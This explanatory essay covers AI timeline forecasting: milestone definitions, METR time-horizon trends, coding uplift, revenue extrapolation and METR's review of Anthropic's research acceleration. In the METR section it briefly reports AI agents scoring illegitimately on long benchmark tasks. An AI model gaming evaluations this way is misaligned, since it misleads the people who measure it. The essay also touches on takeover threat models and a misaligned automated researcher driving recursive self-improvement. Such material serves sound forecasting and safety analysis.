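# Forecasting when transformative AI and dangerous misalignment will arrive

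## What timeline forecasts are trying to date

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. Academics, forecasting groups and AI companies publish them, often as probabilities over future years rather than a single date. Much of the interest comes from people worried about misalignment, which means an AI pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers can switch off and retrain a weak misaligned system, but they may not be able to do that with one that outmatches them, so those worried about misalignment want to know when such a system will exist.

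Most people ask when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do almost everything. The term is loose enough that two forecasters can agree about every future event and still give dates decades apart, because one applies it to an early event and the other to a late one.

Another term, transformative AI, is defined by its consequences and means AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a series of essays around it in 2021. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he focused on AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These forecasts predate ChatGPT and don't represent a current view. He expected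 readers to find them too wild and spent most of the essay on that reaction.

### The milestones in order

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the word AGI in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and uses narrower milestones instead. Other forecasters now use several of these milestones.

The earliest milestone concerns programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could pass this point and still find its engineers worth keeping. For modelling purposes, the AI Futures Project requires the AI to match the company's whole human coding staff working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing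 power. Without a limit like this, a system too expensive to use could count.

AI research takes both coding and what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing a direction, picking experiments worth running and learning the right lessons from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has both skills. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say this milestone is reached roughly when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Formally, the AI must qualify as an Automated Coder and match a staff made up, in effect, entirely of copies of the company's top researcher. It can use 1% of the company's computing power for the research side.

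Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the first milestone that covers work outside the AI companies. It is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the system, if placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. A system with this ability would pass even if no employer had started using it.

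Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" to mean that the gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best human at some task is four standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence is eight above the best human. This definition is less exact than it looks, because nobody has observed performance that far above the median and the scale has to be imagined. Many writers use a lower threshold. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, treats a forecast of TED-AI, which on the project's scale need only equal the top experts, as a forecast of superintelligence.

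The developments described so far could all happen inside a data centre. Large effects in the physical world have separate dates. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical capability from deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. Purchasing decisions, regulation, construction and habit stand between a working system and a changed economy. Forecasters have proposed various thresholds for this change. Karnofsky thought that the AI he described could push world economic growth from a few percent a year to 100% or more. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord offers others, such as AI having made half of all people permanently unemployable or having doubled the global rate of technological progress.

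The last event discussed here is the point of no return, which has no fixed place in the sequence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as the time after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change how things turn out. He lists it separately from a visible AI takeover and from human extinction, and he expects the loss of control to be gradual. People could lose the ability to change course well before the physical world looked very different, and that possibility is a large part of why misalignment worries forecasters.

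### Why the automation of AI research comes first

Forecasters who worry about misalignment try to date the Superhuman AI Researcher before anything else because a company could use it to help build a better AI, which could then do better research. Mowshowitz expects this process, called recursive self-improvement, to lead quickly from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI or superintelligence. The early rounds need no robots or customers, only computers that the company already has, so a manageable system could become unmanageable with little outward warning. Forecasters who care mainly about jobs would have little reason to focus on this milestone, since the system is narrow and most people would never encounter it.

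The AI researcher's own alignment matters too, because it would do the work that shapes its successors. Lifland and his co-authors wrote in November that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement would leave people in an extremely bad position. If they are right, alignment has to work by the time AI research is automated, and waiting until TED-AI would be too late.

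All of this depends on the step from automated research to general superintelligence, which is open to dispute. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often accept the first claim but doubt the second. They argue that an AI could be superb at AI research and still lack data about other fields, which somebody would have to collect. This disagreement is reason enough to date SAR and TED-AI separately.

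Public definitions aren't based on this reasoning, and they can be much looser or stricter. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the AI of the time already counted as AGI. Surveys use much stricter definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap to deployment, since automating all labour takes economic change as well as capability. Deployment can explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project describes the later milestone as all occupations becoming fully "automatable", which still concerns what machines could do, and machines that outperform people at every task should be most of the way there. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording, since Sarma and colleagues report that a change of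 framing can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

A forecaster can therefore expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and the end of human labour many decades later without contradicting herself.

### Four measures of progress

Forecasters cannot yet directly measure progress toward any of these milestones, so they track other quantities and try to estimate what value each would have when a milestone is reached.

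An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to attempt a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists it as about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, a model from 2025.

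GPT-5's time horizon of roughly two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human times are those of someone new to the project, like a freelancer, so the horizon doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do any two-hour piece of office work. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

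The best models have since moved far beyond two hours. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, put them at about a human work week in November in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR had warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

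Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with four times as much computing power, and better algorithms can now reach any given level of ability with a third of the computation, effective compute has gone up twelvefold. Calculating effective compute therefore requires deciding how to measure ability. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in August 2026, when its website switched to showing a capability index by default.

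The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Any single benchmark eventually stops distinguishing between good models because they all get nearly everything right. To combine the tests, Epoch AI estimates their relative difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model earns a higher score for doing well on harder tests. The scale is arbitrary, like that of chess ratings, and has no upper limit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of ECI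 points.

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work. Tadepalli, for example, wrote a review in eight hours that he thinks would have taken a full working week without AI, an uplift of about 5. He adds that this was one burst of work and not much of a guide to the rest of what he does, though he might well have answered "5" if surveyed. Uplift figures can also be limited to one kind of work, as coding uplift is to programming. A laboratory whose staff all work twice as fast does not make progress twice as fast, because the staff still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Forecasters therefore distinguish the uplift to people's work from the acceleration of overall progress.

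### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

A forecast can be about what will happen, all things considered, or about what will happen if some condition holds. The AI Futures Project adopted the second kind in August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that their dates would from then on be conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it. They admitted that they had not been clear about this before. Their documentation had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, but some of them had in practice assumed there would be none. The group's older dates may therefore not be directly comparable with its newer ones.

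A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown can differ greatly from one that allows for it. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and a 25% chance that a slowdown will be strict enough to rule it out by then. Her unconditional probability is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, which is below even odds although her view of the technology hasn't changed.

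Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040. A group can call for a delay while forecasting very rapid progress if nobody acts, and the forecast is then part of its case for acting. But a conditional forecast is harder to score. If governments or companies impose a serious slowdown in 2027, that year will not show whether the forecast was any good.

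### The spread in December 2026

Current forecasts range from about a year to well over a decade from now. The table lists one forecaster for each position. A median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

| Distance from December 2026 | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About one year | Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 November 2026 |
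| Three to five years | Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host, as reported by Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | Reported 18 November 2026 |
| A decade or more | Toby Ord, writing for Forethought | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years | 2026 |

The events differ from row to row. Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is compatible with the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so both could be right. Ord's range starts in about 2029, so even he thinks a date before Patel's is possible.

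## Extrapolating a trend to a first date

The AI Futures Project's dates for the Automated Coder start from an extrapolation. The forecaster picks an indicator that rises as AI improves, fits a growth rate to its past values, decides what value it will have when the milestone arrives, and works out when it will get there. If the indicator doubles in a fixed time, the last step takes one line:

time remaining = doubling time × log2(milestone value ÷ present value)

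The wait depends on the logarithm of the milestone value, so setting that value twice as high adds only one doubling time. But overestimating the doubling time by 50% makes the whole wait 50% too long.

By August 2026 the project was deriving a date from each of three indicators: METR's time horizon, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. It got a fourth date by comparing events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*.

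### METR's time horizon

The curve that METR originally fitted to each AI's results has a simple formula:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A higher α means a more capable AI, and a higher β means that its success rate drops faster as tasks get longer. Both sides equal zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). METR then plots each AI's horizon against its release date. The fit does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The exponential growth on the plot is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

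The first version of METR's time-horizon study, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and found much faster growth in recent years.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

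The choice of starting year therefore makes a large difference, and forecasters have guessed both too high and too low. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two that month. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* erred in the other direction, with a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours in February 2026 and corrected the figure to about 12 in early March, which was already half the guess with almost ten months left.

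The trend may have sped up because companies have been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small part of its budget much faster than the whole. METR's November update, which added far longer tasks, still found exponential growth in some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

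The doubling time holds up well against some kinds of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shift a forecast by about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

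Changing the tasks has a larger effect. METR's new task set lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though most of the tasks were the same. The long tasks, which matter most for today's models, are the least well measured. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest would take. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the AI had got its score illegitimately.

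Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem: multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. They found that tasks get barely any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that starts in 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, begins within that easier range and could exaggerate the speed of progress. But growth didn't slow once models passed 30 minutes. The horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

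The bigger difficulty is the milestone value, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. The AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite value would be enough. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, lowered the 80% time horizon he requires from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change reflects his judgement of how useful the model seemed, which can't be confirmed from the plot.

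Suppose the milestone is a 50% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 takes 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the milestone arrives in summer 2028. It arrives in early 2030 at METR's long-run rate and in late 2027 at the rate since 2024. Raising the requirement to three working years adds only about six months if horizons double every four months. Using the 80% horizon, as Kokotajlo does, adds more. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, a gap of about two and a half doublings, or ten months at the same four-month rate.

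A threefold error in the requirement is therefore tolerable, but the uncertainty may be far larger, because the same AI has very different horizons on different kinds of work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's work, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The longest and shortest of these horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which equals about two years of progress at four months per doubling. The shortest seems the most relevant, because an Automated Coder has to replace engineers in their ordinary work.

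Ramez Naam thinks the shortfall on ordinary work is much bigger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation. Redwood Research sees no rapid widening. A fixed gap of 33 times would delay the milestone by about 20 months, whereas a widening gap would mean that the doubling time is wrong for real work. Naam's comparison doesn't settle whether the gap is widening, because he had to estimate METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and some of his gap may come from that conversion.

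For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such weak judgement is a bigger obstacle to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs research taste, than to an Automated Coder, so a date forecast for an Automated Coder can't simply be reused for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

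### Coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to favour coding uplift at the leading companies as its indicator. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the project tracks uplift minus 1, the extra speed AI provides, and assumes this grows exponentially. Its simplest model has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives.

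The extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

All three inputs are judgements. To estimate the present uplift, Kokotajlo weighed a METR experiment that found 1.04x to 1.2x, an April survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4x, and a private estimate of 1.7x for research work as a whole. METR thought its result was biased downward because people who expected AI to help them had been less willing to take part, so Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly the lowest believable value.

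The doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The speed gained over the 1x baseline grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project thought this was too fast to extrapolate because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Correcting for that gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

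He argued that even if employees overrate their own tools, the doubling time is unaffected as long as they always overstate the extra speed by the same factor. Only a growing bias would distort it. But 1.25x is one survey's median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while 4x is the other survey's geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth could come from the change in group or type of average.

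Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Time from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift of 32x at the milestone | 25 months | September 2028 |

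The 3.6-month doubling time is close to what the surveys imply, and 1.04x is the bottom of a range from an experiment. Both are defensible, but the first gives a forecast of about one year from December 2026, and the second gives three to five years. Two people can therefore use the same model and milestone and reach different forecasts because one believes what programmers report about themselves and the other doesn't.

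The sceptic's date could easily be even later. If she rejects the staff surveys as a guide to present uplift, she has little reason to accept a doubling time based on them. With a present uplift of 1.04x and a doubling time of 7 months, the milestone moves to late 2031.

The milestone value has a comparatively modest effect. Replacing 20x with 32x, the median uplift at the Automated Coder in the project's full model, adds less than four months. This is largely why the project prefers uplift to time horizon.

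A reader who commented on the August post raised a more basic objection. Uplift describes people working with AI, but the milestone requires AI to work without them, so the reader asked why any speed-up, however large, should show that a company could dismiss its programmers. A simple calculation supports the objection. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people still had to do the remaining 5%, programmers would work 20 times as fast, which is exactly Kokotajlo's milestone value, but the company still could not ship anything without them.

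The full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually manages all of them. The project considers a ceiling at 100% unrealistic because people would then always be better at some important coding tasks. That seems right in the long run, but it doesn't establish whether AI will master the last few tasks soon after the rest. An uplift trend can't show this until AI gets close to those tasks.

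### Revenue

Revenue is a useful measure because it reflects real spending by customers. The AI Futures Project relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point increase in the score. In August, the project estimated that ECI scores were rising by 15 points a year, which implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. Anthropic's revenue had grown at that pace for several years.

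The project uses the ECI as an intermediate step instead of plotting revenue directly against time, so the forecast can respond if data centre construction slows or if AI speeds up research. The forecaster then guesses how much the leading company will be earning when it has just built an Automated Coder, finds the ECI score that goes with that revenue, and reads off the model's forecast date for AI reaching that score.

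Nobody knows the right revenue requirement, and a wrong one shifts the forecast date by a fair amount. The project expects revenue growth to slow, but its median estimate of the current rate is 5-fold to 7-fold a year. At that rate, if one forecaster's requirement is ten times another's, their dates will differ by 14 to 17 months.

Revenue also depends on many things besides capability. A company can earn more without building a better model, by allocating more of its computing power to customers or changing its prices. Customers may also take years to adopt something that already works. The project acknowledges that revenue might not rise exponentially with capability even without these complications, and says it tried to allow for them intuitively when choosing its numbers. It gives revenue less weight than uplift.

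### The pace of a written scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Comparing events with this scenario therefore gives an estimate of how fast the world is moving relative to it. If a quantity has risen half as much as it does in the scenario over the same period, for example, its pace is 0.5.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the project had raised this to 70–90%. Stretching the scenario's timeline to match the pace gives a date. In the scenario, the Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 1.75 years become 2.33, and it arrives in mid-2027. A pace of 70–90% gives dates from March to October 2027, and a pace of 60% gives early 2028.

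These dates are earlier than the one from the simple uplift model because the scenario already includes a great deal of acceleration, and stretching it by a constant factor keeps that acceleration. If AI research speeds up less than the scenario assumed, the pace will fall over time. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected some slowing because they thought computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly.

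The overall figure also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average their results. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The two preferred the lower figures.

Averages can also hide a serious miss. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted value when the overall figure was 65%. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had pulled up the average, and the blog complained that neither shows much about what AI can do in the real world. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The project also attributed part of the uplift shortfall to having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. But automated research drives the scenario from 2027 onwards, so being far behind on uplift is worse than being far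 behind on most other measures.

The largest miss was on a survey of how prominent AI is in people's minds, and it probably shouldn't count. In the discussion under the August post, Lifland and colleagues accepted that public awareness has no bearing on how fast AI improves. Excluding the survey would have raised the estimated pace and made the projected date earlier.

### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

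The calculations so far have mostly assumed a constant doubling time. In a superexponential trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which changes the forecast more than it might seem.

If the horizon starts at Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches one working year in summer 2028 and ten working years in autumn 2029. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, those dates become late 2027 and spring 2028. In that case, the total of the doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ...) approaches 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length by June 2029.

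If a forecaster accepts such a trend, the horizon an Automated Coder would need has little effect on her forecast, because the trend reaches all long horizons at nearly the same time. If she assumes steady exponential growth, the required horizon matters more, and an AI with an infinite horizon never arrives. The AI Futures Project gives this as a main reason for relying less on time horizons, since people who look at the same data disagree strongly about which kind of growth to expect.

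METR compared several fits to its data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential did much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The superexponential line in *AI 2027* was much too high in its first year. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and another forum user replied that the *AI 2027* line was at four hours for the end of 2025. METR later measured a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons was similar to GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was only about an hour.

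The trend could still bend upward. METR's formula gives the horizon as 2^(α/β), where β reflects how steeply an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, so the horizon grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that β has been falling, which would make infinite horizons plausible at some finite date. The post describes its evidence as noisy, and the decline across companies became statistically significant only with Opus 4.5. Nguyen and Fithian found that curves sharing a single β across all AIs predicted unseen results better than curves with a separate β for each, on eleven of twelve measures. Some of the apparent decline in β may therefore be noise.

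The AI Futures Project expects growth in uplift to look exponential for some time and then speed up as the Automated Coder gets close, partly because AI will be helping to improve AI. If so, an exponential fit would give dates that are somewhat too late. In November, Lifland and colleagues again extrapolated self-reported uplift, this time to the harder milestone of a Superhuman AI Researcher, and got mid-2028. They thought that assuming exponential growth might be too conservative and the self-reports too optimistic, in which case the errors would at least partly cancel out.

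### Whether agreement between the methods is evidence

In August, the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the Automated Coder. He was struck that they had agreed "independently", which made him slightly more confident. He said he had guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would give.

Agreement between methods can be strong evidence when the methods are independent. Suppose three methods each have a typical error of 12 months. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the three has a typical error of about 7 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has a typical error of about 11 months, so the second and third methods add almost nothing.

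A high correlation is likely here because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and his general impression of how close AI is to replacing programmers could have influenced each choice. He had already shortened his time horizon requirement in April because a single model impressed him. The forecasters admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before settling his own uplift figures.

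The methods also share parts of their model. In the full model, each indicator only helps to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The date on which a company reaches that amount comes from a single projection of computing power and better algorithms, so if that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early. The scenario's pace isn't independent either, since it draws on benchmarks, uplift and revenue. Changing the shared model can move the forecast a lot. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, its date for full coding automation moved three to five years later.

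The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent with one another, though they could still be mistaken. If his views on revenue had implied 2035 while his views on uplift implied 2028, he would have had to revise at least one of them.

Giving the same methods to different people is a better test. When Lifland and colleagues published their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Some of that spread comes from adjustments they made after running the model, such as the extra time Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in it. Still, they shared a model and had access to the same evidence, and their medians were spread over more than two years, whereas the three methods had given Kokotajlo nearly the same date. A reader remarked that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not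 moved closer together over the years, and one of the authors agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

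## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Forecasters disagree about present uplift, even though it should be the easiest input to agree on because it describes what is happening now. Anthropic's staff survey put the uplift from Mythos Preview at 4x, but Ryan Greenblatt's guess, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, was about 1.55x. He wrote that if he came to believe the 4x figure, his median for the Automated Coder would tentatively drop from four years away to about 1.3. He also thought this disagreement was unusually tractable, because better evidence from inside the company could change minds on both sides. METR went into Anthropic in August 2026 to collect some of that evidence.

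### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR relied on records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models.

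Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The data included models that Anthropic never released, which METR dated by the day most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace.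 He also notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate of the speedup was about 1.7.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It accounts for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of which models to include or how to construct the scale. An index like this has no natural unit, so the amount a model gains by solving harder tasks depends on how the statistician spaces those tasks along the scale. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

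Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The baseline is also a worry, because Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, as METR acknowledged. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress among reasoning models was roughly two to three times as fast as among other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, almost a year before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, so it mixes a slow period with a faster one. Some of the 1.9 could therefore come from Anthropic's move to reasoning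 models rather than from AI speeding up its research.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

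The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's employees had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. For now, AI mostly assists people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

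### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw things it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its responsible scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

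The loss is serious because the published evidence is weaker than the missing evidence. A reader who has only the benchmark scores can defend any value from 1.1 to 2.9 and has almost no way to test the 80% figure. The missing estimates of algorithmic progress matter most for forecasting. Without them, every calculation in the rest of this debate has to work backwards from the total, inferring the speed of Anthropic's research from the speed of its models.

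METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work, and that METR could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also said that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides computing power between capabilities and safety, and that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this.

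Anthropic's own estimates provide some support for a figure near 2. In its public risk report in August, the company said the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The company and METR reached similar conclusions, but they used much of the same data and would share any error in it.

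### From the speed of progress to the speed of researchers

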